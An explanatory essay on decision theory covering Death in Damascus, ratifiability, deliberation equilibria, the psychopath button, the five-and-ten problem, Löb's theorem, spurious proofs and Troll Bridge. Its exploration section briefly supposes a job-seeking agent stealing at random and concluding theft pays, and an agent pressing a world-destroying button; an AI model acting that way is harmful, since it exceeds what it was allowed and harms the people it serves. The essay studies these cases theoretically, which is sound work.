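In another example, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, and he thinks his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, he would probably never have been born. Suppose he values a life without children at 10, a life with them at 2 and not existing at 0, and he is 90 percent sure that his father followed FDT. If FDT recommends having children, he gets 2. If it recommends having none, he has only a 10 percent chance of existing, so his expected value is 0.1 × 10 = 1. FDT therefore recommends having children. But he already exists, so his real choice is between 10 and 2. The hitchhiker could at least say that she was rescued because of her own willingness to pay, but this man exists because of his father's choice.

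Schwarz suggests that changing what people want is another way to get the advantages of refusing blackmail. A proud man who would rather be ruined than give in to a blackmailer will refuse under CDT, and blackmailers who know this will leave him alone.

### From the best policy to the best act

Both sides agree that a player who could bind herself in advance to pay Omega should do so. Schwarz says the same about binding oneself to take one box. But someone who has bound herself has no decision left to make. According to LessWrong, the disagreement is about people who didn't bind themselves in advance.

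The argument for paying is that paying after tails was the best policy before the toss, the coin landed tails, and so the player should pay now. That conclusion doesn't follow without a further premise:

- A chooser should do what the policy that looked best beforehand prescribes, even if she now knows that another act would leave her better off.

Followers of FDT and updateless choice accept this premise. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory* finds similar ideas in academic philosophy, including Edward McClennen's "resolute choice" and Christopher Meacham's rule, "do as you would have bound yourself to do". Demski defends the premise by arguing that a decision problem should include how people get into it. The bomb story includes the predictor's error rate, so he thinks we should judge a chooser by how she does across all the situations the predictor might put her in.

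MacAskill, Schwarz and Bentham's Bulldog reject the premise. Schwarz thinks that how a situation arose is generally irrelevant to the right choice in it. MacAskill would evaluate dispositions and acts separately, so it can be right to become someone who refuses blackmail but wrong to refuse it. A commenter on *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* similarly says that a rational decision algorithm can produce an irrational action. Separating the two evaluations removes the apparent contradiction, but the player still has to decide whether to hand over $100.

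*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory* offers her a reason based on loyalty to her past self. It recommends that everyone commit now to doing whatever it would have been good to commit to in advance. A person who has done this pays Omega to keep her commitment, even if paying is irrational by the usual standards. This gives no reason to pay to someone who never made the commitment. If someone did make it and can still break it, she needs a reason to keep it when she would do better by breaking it. If she can't break it, she has to pay, and nobody disputes that binding herself was a good idea.

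The premise can also require a sacrifice from other people. In the earlier surgeon example, a foundation would have saved 1,000 people after heads if it had predicted that she would go to the island after tails. Before the toss, the policy of going there after tails saved 0.5 × 1,000 − 0.5 × 25 = 487.5 more lives in expectation. If she accepts the premise, she goes to the island even after learning that the coin landed tails, and 25 people die whom she could have saved at the clinic.

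## Why can a decision undermine the beliefs behind it?

A man meets Death in the market in Damascus. Death looks surprised and tells him, "I am coming for you tomorrow." The man flees to Aleppo, and Death finds him there the next day. Death explains that he was surprised to see the man in Damascus because he already knew their appointment was in Aleppo.

Gibbard and Harper (1978) based the decision problem *Death in Damascus* on this story. Death works from an appointment book, and a person dies only if the book names the city where he will be. Suppose the man knows that the book relies on predictions made in advance, which are right 99 percent of the time whichever city a person chooses. He values living at 10 and dying at 0, and travelling to Aleppo reduces either value by 1.

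What he believes about the book depends on what he expects to do. If his credence that he will go to Aleppo is p, then his credence that the book says Aleppo is 0.99p + 0.01(1 − p), or 0.01 + 0.98p. On the causal reading he holds the book fixed, so:

- going to Aleppo is worth 10 × (0.99 − 0.98p) − 1 = 8.9 − 9.8p
- staying in Damascus is worth 10 × (0.01 + 0.98p) = 0.1 + 9.8p

| Credence that he will go (p) | Credence that the book says Aleppo | Value of Aleppo | Value of Damascus |
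| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.01 | 8.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.25 | 0.255 | 6.45 | 2.55 |
| 0.449 | 0.45 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.745 | 1.55 | 7.45 |
| 1 | 0.99 | −0.9 | 9.9 |

At first he assumes he will stay at home, so Aleppo looks better by 8.8 and he decides to go. Once he expects to go, he is almost sure that the book lists Aleppo, and staying looks better by 10.8. If he then decides to stay, Aleppo looks better again.

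Unlike the man, a follower of CDT who faces Newcomb's problem doesn't want to change her decision once she has made it. Taking both boxes looks $1,000 better to her whatever she expects to do, so she still prefers it after her beliefs change.

He could avoid going back and forth by calculating only once. Arbital's *Death in Damascus* supposes that he starts with a 0.01 percent credence in suddenly traveling to Aleppo. He then concludes that Damascus is almost certainly the fatal city and flees to Aleppo, but the expected utility he relied on is wrong by the time he acts on it.

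Under EDT he has no such trouble, because the values of going and staying don't depend on p. Given that he goes, he has a 1 percent chance of living, so going is worth 0.1 − 1 = −0.9, while staying is worth 0.1. He therefore stays and avoids the journey. Followers of FDT also stay, which Yudkowsky and Soares consider rather obviously correct.

### The book doesn't change

The man's decision changes his beliefs about the appointment but not the appointment itself, though it can seem to change it retroactively. Suppose the book says Aleppo. As he wavers, his credence that it says Aleppo may rise from 0.01 to 0.99 and fall again, while the entry stays the same. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* makes this explicit in its version of the story, where the prediction is settled and the man's choice has no effect on it.

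Backward causation would remove the loop. If going to Aleppo caused the book to say Aleppo 99 percent of the time, and staying caused it to say Damascus just as often, then under CDT going would have a value of −0.9 and staying a value of 0.1, whatever he expected to do, so he would stay. He is stuck only because he thinks his choice is evidence about the book but has no influence on it.

Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019), in *The philosopher's paradox*, say that a player's final choice in Newcomb's problem reveals what she is like, possibly even to herself, but doesn't put the million in the box. They also discuss Spohn's proposal that the decision itself occurs at the time of the predictor's interview and causes both the prediction and the act. Spohn admits that it sounds strange to be committed to a choice before thinking about it. Viger, Hoefer and Viger compare a decision to a golf swing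 and prefer to say that the predictor sees its first stage during the interview.

If the man in Damascus thought of his decision this way, he could count the book among its effects and stay at home. A causal decision theorist would answer that the first stage is over and the man can influence only what comes after it.

### Decisions that survive being made

Richard Jeffrey, the philosopher who gave EDT its standard form, called an act ratifiable if it still looks best once the chooser is sure she will do it. He introduced the test in 1983 to defend a version of EDT that recommends taking both boxes.

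The ratifiability test separates deciding from acting. Suppose the player in Newcomb's problem has decided to take one box, then imagines taking both at the last moment. On the causal reading, taking both looks $1,000 better than taking one, so one-boxing is not ratifiable. If she has decided to take both, switching to one box looks $1,000 worse, so two-boxing is ratifiable.

Viger and colleagues describe a player in Newcomb's problem who convinces herself that she will take one box, infers that the predictor must be convinced too, and then takes both. The predictor can also foresee this change of mind, so she will probably find the opaque box empty.

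In the Death in Damascus case, neither act is ratifiable, because whether the man decides to go to Aleppo or stay in Damascus, he would then prefer the other. A rule that allowed only ratifiable acts would forbid both, even though he must do one of them.

*No Regrets* (Arntzenius 2007) argues that it is irrational to make a decision you know you will regret, and finds both standard theories unsatisfactory. Its case against EDT is a small version of Newcomb's problem. Mary types her choice into a computer, then sees what is in the boxes before anyone acts on what she typed. Box B holds $1, and box A holds $10 if a 90 percent reliable predictor expected her to take only A. When she types, EDT values taking only A at $9 and taking both at $2. But she knows that whatever she sees in the boxes, she will wish she had typed "both". A follower of CDT would have typed "both" and had no regrets.

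Arntzenius explains why foreseeable regret matters by comparing a chooser's future self to a friend who has the same values and more information, and whose advice she should surely take. The comparison works well for Mary, whose future self has looked in the boxes, but less well for the man in Damascus. His future self's only extra information is what he decided, and that information becomes false if he takes the advice.

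### Deliberating until the beliefs settle

The man's credence swings between 0 and 1 because he treats each calculation as final. Skyrms developed a model in which a chooser adjusts his credence gradually. After each calculation, the man would become a little more confident that he will do whatever looks better, revise his beliefs about the book to match, and calculate again. Arntzenius and Joyce have proposed similar theories.

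Suppose he starts with p at 0.2. Aleppo is worth 6.94 and Damascus 2.06, so he raises p to 0.3. Aleppo still looks better at 0.3 and at 0.4, where it is worth 4.98 and Damascus 4.02, so he keeps raising p. At 0.5 Aleppo is worth 4 and Damascus 5, so he lowers p. By taking smaller and smaller steps, he settles at about 0.449, where both are worth 4.5 and he has no reason to change p.

He was bound to find such a point, because Aleppo's advantage is 8.8 − 19.6p, which falls smoothly from 8.8 to −10.8 as p rises from 0 to 1 and so passes through zero. Arntzenius uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, from topology, to show that a resting point exists for any finite number of acts and states, as long as a small change in the chooser's credences never causes a sudden change in how he revises them. The proof wouldn't cover a predictor who pays only people who end up less than certain of what they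 will do, because the slightest doubt would then be worth a lot of money. Arntzenius thinks no physical system could work like that.

There can be several resting points. In another example from the textbook chapter, a woman may take one of three boxes, which a demon has filled according to its prediction of her choice. Suppose the demon is never wrong.

| | Demon predicted red | Demon predicted green | Demon predicted transparent |
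| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Take red | £120 | £90 | £100 |
| Take green | £130 | £70 | £100 |
| Take transparent | £100 | £100 | £100 |

If she thinks the three predictions equally likely, red is worth about £103 and the others £100 each. Once she is sure she will take red, green looks better. Once she is sure of green, transparent looks better. Once she is sure of transparent, all three are worth £100, so she has no reason to change her mind again. But if she adjusts her credences gradually, she may instead settle on a credence of 2/3 that she will take red and 1/3 that she will take green. Red and green are then each worth £110 to her, and the transparent box is still worth £100.

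Arntzenius says that an ideally rational person would be at the resting point with the highest utility, and Schwarz also prefers to allow only the best resting points. That would rule out the transparent box here. However, the woman will never get £110. She will get £120 if she takes red and £70 if she takes green.

### Why do both cities look worth 4.5?

The same thing happens in the Damascus case. At his resting point, the man's credence that the book lists Aleppo is 0.45. On the causal reading, he would have a 55 percent chance of living if he went to Aleppo and a 45 percent chance if he stayed. Yet he also believes that he has a 99 percent chance of dying tomorrow, because the book is 99 percent reliable both for people who go and for people who stay.

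These beliefs are consistent. His 55 percent comes from his overall credence about the book. Given that he actually goes to Aleppo, his chance of living is only 1 percent, but CDT doesn't use that number.

The figure of 4.5 would be right if the man decided by flipping a fair coin whose result nobody could foresee. Whatever the book said, he would live half the time and travel half the time, for an average of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1 = 4.5. The man in the story has no such coin, and Yudkowsky and Soares complain that a follower of CDT reasons as though Death could predict all of his behavior except this final decision.

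A causal decision theorist can reply that the 4.5 is for comparing acts, not for forecasting, and that a man who is almost certain to die can still ask whether he would be any safer in the other city. That seems fair while he has only two options, since both get the same inflated figure, but it becomes a problem if he has a third. Suppose he can hire a hiding place that Death never visits, at a cost of 6. Living there would be worth 10 − 6 = 4. Since this is less than 4.5, he turns it down at his resting point, and 99 out of 100 people who do that will die.

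Spencer and Wells have a case of this general kind, called the Frustrater. Solomon, in *Risk averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, thinks that people who favor its third option are showing ordinary risk aversion. If so, a causal decision theorist can adopt a version of CDT that allows for risk aversion, or dismiss it as irrational, as some people do in other cases. Risk aversion would easily explain why someone prefers a certain 4 to a gamble worth 4.5. But if the hiding place cost 9, hiding would be worth only 1, and a man would have to be extremely cautious to prefer that to a nearly even chance of 10. Most people would probably still tell him to hide.

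### The psychopath button

In 2007 Andy Egan published a case in which following the first calculation has worse results. A man can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like a world without psychopaths, but he cares more about staying alive, and he thinks only a psychopath would be likely to press the button.

Arntzenius calls the man Johnny and gives him these utilities:

| | He is a psychopath | He isn't |
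| --- | --- | --- |
| Press | −100 | 10 |
| Don't press | 0 | 0 |

Johnny starts with a credence of only 0.01 that he is a psychopath. His conditional credence is 0.9 given that he presses the button and 0 given that he doesn't. On the causal reading, pressing the button is worth 0.01 × (−100) + 0.99 × 10 = 8.9, so it looks clearly better than not pressing it.

If he decides to press it, his credence that he is a psychopath rises to 0.9. Pressing is then worth 0.9 × (−100) + 0.1 × 10 = −89, so he wants to reverse his decision. If he becomes sure that he won't press it, he also becomes sure that he isn't a psychopath, and pressing is worth 10.

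His beliefs settle when his credence that he is a psychopath is 1/11, because pressing is then worth 0, the same as not pressing. This requires his credence that he will press to be 10/99, or about 10 percent. (The figures printed in the article differ slightly, but these follow from its utilities and credences.) So he should press according to the first calculation, but he is indifferent once his beliefs settle.

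Philosophers disagree about whether Egan's psychopath button case refutes CDT. *Causal Decision Theory is Safe from Psychopaths* (2019) describes the objection that CDT recommends pressing the button, a seemingly absurd act that will almost certainly kill the person who presses it, but argues that the case isn't a counterexample. Schwarz says that under CDT a rational person should become undecided about pressing the button and unsure whether he is a psychopath, rather than decide to press it. In *Smokers and psychos*, Ahmed (2010) argues that if Newcomb's problem doesn't already refute CDT, Egan's cases don't either, because someone who can ignore the bad news in taking both boxes can also ignore the bad news in pressing the button.

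Solomon suggests that risk aversion may explain some of the resistance to pressing. At the resting point, pressing is a gamble between 10 and −100, while not pressing gives Johnny a certain 0, so even slight caution should lead him not to press. But this only moves the resting point. As he becomes surer that he won't press, he also becomes surer that he isn't a psychopath, and before long the gamble is attractive even if he is cautious.

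### What is the undecided man supposed to do?

At his resting point, the man in Damascus knows how confident he should be that he will go to Aleppo, but he still doesn't know whether to go.

*Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) reports two views. Joyce and Arntzenius prescribe a mixed act, fleeing with a certain probability (0.474 with the paper's payoffs). In a model by Skyrms and Simon Huttegger, the man can only flee or stay, so he remains undecided. Some philosophers see nothing wrong with that when the two options are perfectly symmetrical, as they would be if travel were free.

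It isn't clear what a mixed act is for someone who has no coin to flip. Arntzenius points out that people rarely have a chance device they can set to a probability of their choice, and that having one would create a different problem with many more options. He tentatively proposes instead that making a mixed decision is just ending deliberation with certain credences about what one will do. The theory is then a way to evaluate those credences rather than acts. Arntzenius admits that this is "odd, to say the least", since someone who wants to know whether to press a button will learn only how confident he should be that he will press it.

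In *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, Plommer (2015) objects that in many of these cases Arntzenius and David Wallace's answer depends on miscalculating expected utility. Plommer tentatively prefers Joyce's account, which involves a similar process of deliberation.

Perhaps the man may simply pick, as he would between two identical cans of soup. In the Damascus case the choice matters little, since he will probably die anyway and can lose only what he spends on the journey. But if Johnny may simply pick, he may press the button, and 90 percent of the people who press it die. The tie is also easily broken, because once Johnny notices his hand moving toward the button, he has new evidence that he is a psychopath.

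### Doing without a credence in your own act

All of these calculations use the man's credence that he will go to Aleppo. Levi and Spohn rule out such credences during deliberation, which would seem to prevent the loop.

Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, argues from bets. Suppose a woman prefers tea to coffee, and someone offers her a ticket that pays $10 if she chooses tea. She should be willing to pay anything up to $10 for it, because she can buy the ticket, choose tea and collect. If her credence that she will choose tea is the highest price she would pay per dollar of winnings, she is already certain that she will choose it. But Levi holds that an option must be a serious possibility for the person choosing. Coffee therefore isn't an option for her, and a theory of rational choice has no options left to rule out.

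Rabinowicz critically examines this argument in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* In a passage that Levi quotes, he says that she may be ready to buy the ticket and choose tea, but not ready to buy the ticket considered on its own, because she may doubt that she will choose tea. Levi answers that while she is deliberating, both the ticket and the tea are up to her, so she has no room for doubt. But the ticket gives her a new reason to choose tea. The price she would pay for it therefore shows what she would do if she had it, which may be very different from what she expected before the offer.

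On Levi's view, a chooser could have such credences without contradiction, but they are a "useless epiphenomenon" as far as her deliberation is concerned.

Alan Hájek's *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016) rejects the ban and suggests many theoretical roles for these credences. One of his objections is that the ban would rule out other credences too. He imagines choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, believing that his wife will be worried if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he can't have a credence about going to Iraq, he can't have one about whether she will be worried. He also finds it odd that onlookers could estimate what he will do when he couldn't, since he has better evidence than they do.

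Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, defend a version of the ban against him. They think that while a person deliberates, her opinion about her own act is suspended, along with any opinions that depend on it. Similarly, a satellite navigation system that is recalculating may still have its old route in memory, but the driver shouldn't follow it. They regard this suspension as a normal part of changing one's mind. They also say that the dispute is partly about what "credence" means, because the ban is trivially false if the word covers every earlier estimate she still has in memory.

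Suppose they are right, and the man in Damascus has no credence about where he will go. He still knows that the book is 99 percent reliable, so his credence that it lists Aleppo has to be 0.01 + 0.98p, where p is his credence that he will go there. Without a value for p, he can only place the value of going to Aleppo between −0.9 and 8.9, and the value of staying in Damascus between 0.1 and 9.9, so CDT can't rank them. If he assigns a definite credence to what the book lists, he commits himself to a credence about where he will go. A credence of 0.45 that it lists Aleppo, for example, implies a credence of 0.449 that he will go there.

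The ban hides the loop without removing it. The ban also ends when he decides. On the road to Aleppo he is allowed to believe he is going there, and he can still turn his horse around. Levi wouldn't see this as a failure of his view, because he had long criticized CDT for needing predictions of one's own acts. The ban does no harm in Newcomb's problem, where a two-boxer doesn't need to know p. EDT doesn't use p in either problem.

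### Does Newcomb's problem contain a regress?

Stephen Maitzen and Garnett Wilson argued in 2003 that Newcomb's problem is ill-formed. To say what the player is choosing, we have to mention the prediction, because it determines what is in the boxes. But the prediction is about her choice, so explaining it requires us to say what she is choosing, which we have not yet done. They concluded that the problem has no solution because nobody has stated it coherently.

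We can identify the choice without mentioning the prediction. The predictor writes down how many boxes the player will pick up at noon tomorrow. Someone who knows nothing about the rules could watch the player at noon and check the note. Her reasoning about the note may never settle, but any confusion she has is about what to believe or do, and there is still a fact about what number is written on the note.

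The setup does break down if the player looks inside the opaque box before choosing. Viger and colleagues describe a "defier", who takes both boxes if she sees the million and takes only the empty box if she doesn't. She does the opposite of whatever the predictor predicts, so it is inconsistent to say both that she is playing this game and that he is right about her 99 percent of the time. In the usual version she can't see inside the box, so she can't make her choice depend on the prediction.

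## How can an agent prove that its better option is worse?

Unlike the man in Damascus, who can't settle on a prediction of what he will do, a computer program with a copy of its own code may be able to prove what it will do. This can lead it to take the worse of two options.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates this with the five-and-ten problem. A program can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and its only goal is to get as much money as possible. It should take the $10. But to compare the bills, it has to consider taking each one, and it may already know that it will take only one.

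### Dividing by zero

Suppose the program follows EDT, always gives the same output for the same input, and knows that it will take the $10. It then assigns probability zero to taking the $5, so the probability that it gets $5, given that it takes the $5, is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. The two-boxer who was certain of her choice had the same problem, but this program has it in every decision because it is always certain which act it will take.

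A programmer could avoid the division by leaving the program slightly unsure what it will do. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, explain why this doesn't help much. Suppose the program takes the $5 unless a cosmic ray has damaged its circuits, in which case it takes the $10. Repairs cost $8. Given that it takes the $10, it needs repairs and ends up with $2, which is less than the $5 it gets otherwise, so it takes the $5. Experience never corrects its beliefs because they are accurate: only a damaged program takes the $10.

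A follower of CDT avoids this mistake by holding the state of the circuits fixed. Taking the $10 is then better by $5 whether or not the circuits need repair.

### A true sentence about the $10

A program could also search for proofs about what each act leads to, instead of using probabilities. In ordinary formal logic, "if A, then C" is false only when A is true and C is false, so it is true whenever A is false.

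| Sentence | If the program takes the $5 | If the program takes the $10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "If it takes the $5, it gets $5" | true | true |
| "If it takes the $10, it gets $10" | true | true |
| "If it takes the $10, it gets $0" | true | false |

When the program takes the $5, both sentences about the $10 are true. They don't contradict each other, because together they imply only that the program doesn't take the $10. A program goes wrong when it treats a sentence of this kind as a prediction of what it would get.

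Demski and Garrabrant describe a program that does so:

- It spends a long time looking for a proof of a sentence of the form "if I take 5, I get x, and if I take 10, I get y", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10.
- If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5.
- Otherwise it takes the $10.

The agent is one program, and the rest of the world is a second program that pays out whatever the agent takes. Each program can refer to its own code and the other's through a standard technique called quining. If the agent searches for long enough for a proof that taking the $10 is worse, it always takes the $5, surprisingly, since the $10 is worth more.

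### Löb's theorem

The explanation is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It applies to formal systems such as Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. For any sentence P:

- If the system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", then it can prove P.

By Löb's theorem, a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" only for sentences P that it can prove anyway. This is surprising, because the conditional sounds like something a system should accept about every sentence. For example, let P be "0 = 1". If arithmetic could prove "if '0 = 1' is provable, then 0 = 1", it could also prove that 0 = 1. But since 0 isn't 1, that conditional amounts to the claim that "0 = 1" has no proof, which means that arithmetic is consistent. So if arithmetic is consistent, it can't prove that it is, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

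The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence that refers to itself. Let L be the sentence "if L is provable, then P". Suppose L is provable. The system can check proofs, so it can prove that L is provable, and combining this with L gives a proof of P. By assumption, if P is provable, then P is true, so P is true. We have now shown that if L is provable, then P. This statement is L, so L is provable, and P follows.

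### How the program ends up with $5

Let P be the sentence "if the program takes 5, it gets 5, and if it takes 10, it gets 0".

1. Suppose P has a proof that the search can reach.
2. The program then finds that proof, or another one that favors the $5, and takes the $5.
3. The world pays out what the program takes, so it gets $5. The first half of P is therefore true.
4. The program doesn't take the $10, so the second half of P is true too, because its if-clause is false.
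5. So if P is provable, P is true.
6. Steps 1 to 5 rely only on the code of the two programs, so arithmetic can prove step 5.
7. By Löb's theorem, P is provable.
8. The program finds a proof and takes the $5.

Every step is valid, and P is true because the program takes the $5, which it does because it has proved P. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof, and they call the general problem one of spurious counterfactuals. The program needed to work out what it would get if it took the $10, but it relied on P, which is true only because the program doesn't take the $10. Thinking for longer doesn't help, because the program hasn't proved anything false that it could later correct.

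People seem to avoid this mistake. Someone who knows she will take the $10 may find it hard to imagine taking the $5, and may even think that if she did, she would have to be blind. But she still takes the $10 because her strange idea is about the worse option, while the program's is about the better one. Demski and Garrabrant use the example because nobody can yet say exactly what people are doing right, even when the task is only to pick the larger sum, and not because they worry that intelligent machines will one day have trouble predicting themselves.

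### Which proof comes first?

Demski and Garrabrant admit that they cheated slightly by having their program take the $5 if it finds a proof and the $10 by default. A fairer program would look for any proof about what its acts lead to, then take the act that comes out better in the first one it finds. Its choice would depend on its search order. If it tried short proofs first, it would take the $10, because it is very easy to prove that taking the $5 yields $5 and taking the $10 yields $10.

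This repair works only while the world is simple. Suppose the honest proof has 50 lines and the shortest spurious one has 5,000. If the payment for taking the $10 is changed to come from a calculation that always produces 10 but takes a million lines to follow, the honest proof needs more than a million lines. The spurious proof doesn't have to follow the calculation, because it is about a payment the program never collects. It still has about 5,000 lines, so the program finds it first.

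A limit on the length of proofs has a similar drawback. A limit of 1,000 lines would exclude the spurious proof, but also the million-line honest proof. Löb's theorem also remains relevant when proof length is limited. The original theorem is about proofs of any length, but Andrew Critch proved a version for limited searches, which *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) restates. Roughly, suppose a sentence is about a program that can search proofs up to length k. If the system can prove, for every large enough k, that the sentence is true if it has a proof within that limit, then the sentence does have such a proof for every large enough k.

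So a short search may be safe where a long one isn't, but it is still unclear how short it has to be. *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists a closely related open problem: if the proof of "if P is provable, then P is true" has k symbols, how many symbols might the shortest proof of P have?

Banning every proof of this kind would also rule out some good results. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion* uses Critch's theorem to analyze a program that cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. When the program plays a copy of itself, each copy's cooperation depends on proving that the other will cooperate. If their search limits are large enough, both find the proof and cooperate.

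### Doing what you can prove you won't do

Another repair is the chicken rule, under which an agent immediately takes any action it can prove it won't take. Suppose a program with this rule could prove that taking the $10 yields $0. It could also prove from the world's code that taking the $10 yields $10, and therefore that it doesn't take the $10. The rule would then make it take the $10, so a false statement about a simple computation would be provable in arithmetic. If arithmetic is consistent, the spurious proof therefore doesn't exist.

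Some programs are protected without an explicit rule. Soares and Fallenstein describe a version of updateless decision theory that considers possible outcomes from best to worst and picks the first policy it can prove leads to one of them. If the program could prove that it wouldn't choose some policy, it could also prove that this policy leads to the best outcome, because anything follows from a false if-clause. It would then choose a policy that provably leads to the best outcome, and it can't consistently prove that it won't make that choice.

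The same method can give bad advice about other programs, because a false if-clause can make an option look too good as well as too bad. Suppose a program always chooses Low, which gets it 1, although Medium would get it 2 and High would get it 3. Since the program provably never chooses Medium, the statement "if it chooses Medium, it gets 3" is provable in arithmetic. The method may then identify Medium as the best choice.

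An agent that follows the chicken rule might do something terrible just because it had proved that it wouldn't. Normally this doesn't happen, because a consistent system never produces the proof. But someone can design a situation in which the mere possibility of this affects the agent's choice.

### Troll Bridge

Abram Demski's *Troll Bridge*, which credits its results to Sam Eisenstat, describes such a situation. An agent can cross a bridge or stay off it. Crossing safely is worth 10 and staying off is worth 0. If the agent crosses for a bad reason, a troll blows up the bridge, which is worth −10. In the simplest version, the troll does this if the agent crosses and Peano arithmetic, the system the agent reasons with, is inconsistent.

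The agent looks for the best payoff it can prove for each act and takes the act with the higher provable payoff. This kind of agent gets the five-and-ten problem right. Under this rule, it crosses only if it has proved that crossing yields 10, or at least 0. Let Q be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10".

1. Suppose Q is provable, and suppose the agent crosses.
2. From its code, it must have proved that crossing yields 10 or 0.
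3. Arithmetic has then proved two different payoffs for crossing, and it can also prove that the agent crosses. So it is inconsistent.
4. The troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
5. So if Q is provable, Q is true.
6. Arithmetic can prove step 5, so by Löb's theorem Q is provable.
7. The agent proves that crossing yields −10 and staying off yields 0, so it stays off.

In this version, Demski objects to the agent's reasons for not crossing, but not to the choice itself. The agent crosses only if it can prove that crossing is good enough, and it can't prove that its own logic is consistent. He thinks it should be unsure what would happen if it crossed, but it is certain that the bridge would explode. It also reasons as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent.

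In another version, the agent uses probabilities, so it can take risks. It is certain of everything it can prove, and it follows a chicken rule that makes it cross if it assigns crossing a probability of zero. Otherwise it chooses the act with the higher expected utility and stays off the bridge if the expected utilities are equal. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule.

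Suppose the agent can prove that crossing yields −10. Its expected utility for crossing is then below 0, so it would cross only because of the chicken rule, and the troll would then blow up the bridge. So if "crossing yields −10" is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, it is therefore provable, and the agent stays off the bridge.

If the agent thought there was a 1 percent chance of an explosion, crossing would have an expected utility of 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8. But it is certain of an explosion if it crosses, so it would stay off even if the explosion had a utility of only −0.000001.

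Demski uses this version to argue against EDT and any other theory in which an agent evaluates an act by adding "I do this" to what it knows and working out what follows. He calls Troll Bridge "the real smoking lesion", after a common name for cases like the smoking gene. The agent refuses to cross the bridge because crossing would be evidence of a flaw in its reasoning, much as the smoker gives up a pleasure because smoking would be evidence of a bad gene.

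### Is the agent right to stay off?

One commenter on *Troll Bridge* thinks the reasoning is sane when put more simply. If the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and therefore that its own logic is consistent. Only an inconsistent system can prove its own consistency, so the bridge will blow up and the agent should not cross.

Demski accepts this as a fair summary but compares the agent to a chess player who could move her queen into danger to force checkmate in four moves. She thinks only poor players put their queens in danger, and a poor player would fumble the checkmate. She therefore expects to fumble it if she makes the move, so she doesn't make it. She ought to judge the move by where it leads and only then decide whether it would be foolish. The commenter replies that someone whose skill varies from day to day might reasonably treat a foolish-looking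 move as a sign that her next moves may be bad too.

Demski concedes that point and says he could imagine accepting the reasoning of the agent that needs proofs, but he doesn't accept it for the agent that uses probabilities. That agent has no independent reason to think crossing is foolish, and it could cross as a calculated risk. Some defenders of choosing by proofs have argued that the agent can control whether arithmetic is consistent, and Demski regards that claim as the crux.

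Another commenter says that the agent's belief about the bridge is right for an onlooker to hold but wrong for the agent to act on. An onlooker who knows the code and sees the agent start to cross should infer that its logic is inconsistent and expect an explosion. "If the agent crosses, the bridge will explode" is then an indicative conditional, like the one about Oswald and the other gunman. It doesn't imply that the bridge would explode if the agent crossed. This distinction explains what is odd about the agent's reasoning, but it helps only an agent that has some other way to work out what would happen.

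### Trying things at random

An agent could learn what an act leads to by sometimes taking it. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* discusses the five-and-ten problem for an agent that uses a logical inductor, a procedure that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and improves them over time. One of the two obstacles is that the agent can't observe the results of acts it doesn't take. If it initially underestimates the payoff from taking the $10 and never takes it, nothing corrects the estimate.

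Under random exploration, the agent occasionally picks an act by chance. Suppose it faces the five-and-ten problem every day, and on 2 percent of days it tosses a coin to decide. It soon learns that the $10 bill is worth $10. After that, it takes the $5 on 1 percent of days, which costs it an average of 5 cents a day. The agent mustn't be able to predict when it will explore, or it could treat those days as a special case and learn nothing about the others.

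The harm is much greater when some acts are disastrous. Demski gives the example of a button that destroys the world. An agent with a 1 in 10,000 chance of pressing it each day would more likely than not press it within 20 years.

An agent can also learn the wrong lesson from exploration. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying for a job as a security guard. The interviewer can read its code and wants someone who wouldn't steal. If the agent steals once at random, the interviewer may not foresee it, or may see no point in punishing such a rare event. The agent could then conclude that stealing is worthwhile. But if it stole routinely, the interviewer would see this in the code and wouldn't hire it.

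Exploration doesn't get the agent across the troll's bridge either, because the troll can also punish crossing at random as a bad reason to cross. If the agent could prove that crossing yields −10, it would cross only by exploring or because of the chicken rule, and the bridge would explode either way. Löb's theorem then applies as before. According to *Troll Bridge*, an exploring agent with a logical inductor might cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 on each trip, and then find the proof and stop. A simple learning program that doesn't reason about logic could keep crossing forever if it started out expecting crossing to be good.

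### Forgetting what you are like

In *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, Chris_Leong (2019) proposes that the agent set aside some of what it knows about itself. In the five-and-ten problem, it forgets everything except that it will take the $5 with some probability p and the $10 otherwise. Each value of p is then a consistent possibility, worth 5p + 10(1 − p) dollars on average. The best value of p is zero, so the agent takes the $10 without any exploration.

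It is hard to know what the agent should forget. Suppose that taking one box leads to a later choice between $1,000 and $2,000, while taking both leads to a later choice between nothing and $10 million. If the agent has forgotten that it prefers more money, it can't tell what it would end up with after either act. Leong's solution is to compare whole policies, which include the later choices.

Leong's scheme is informal, and it fits best when payoffs depend only on what an agent does or what others predict it will do. The troll's response also depends on why the agent crosses the bridge, so it isn't clear what the agent should forget.

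### Supposing something impossible

A program with fixed code and a fixed input has only one possible output. If it provably returns 5, then the assumption that it returns 10 contradicts arithmetic. A counterfactual that starts from such an assumption is called a counterlogical. FDT relies on counterlogicals whenever an agent evaluates an option it won't choose.

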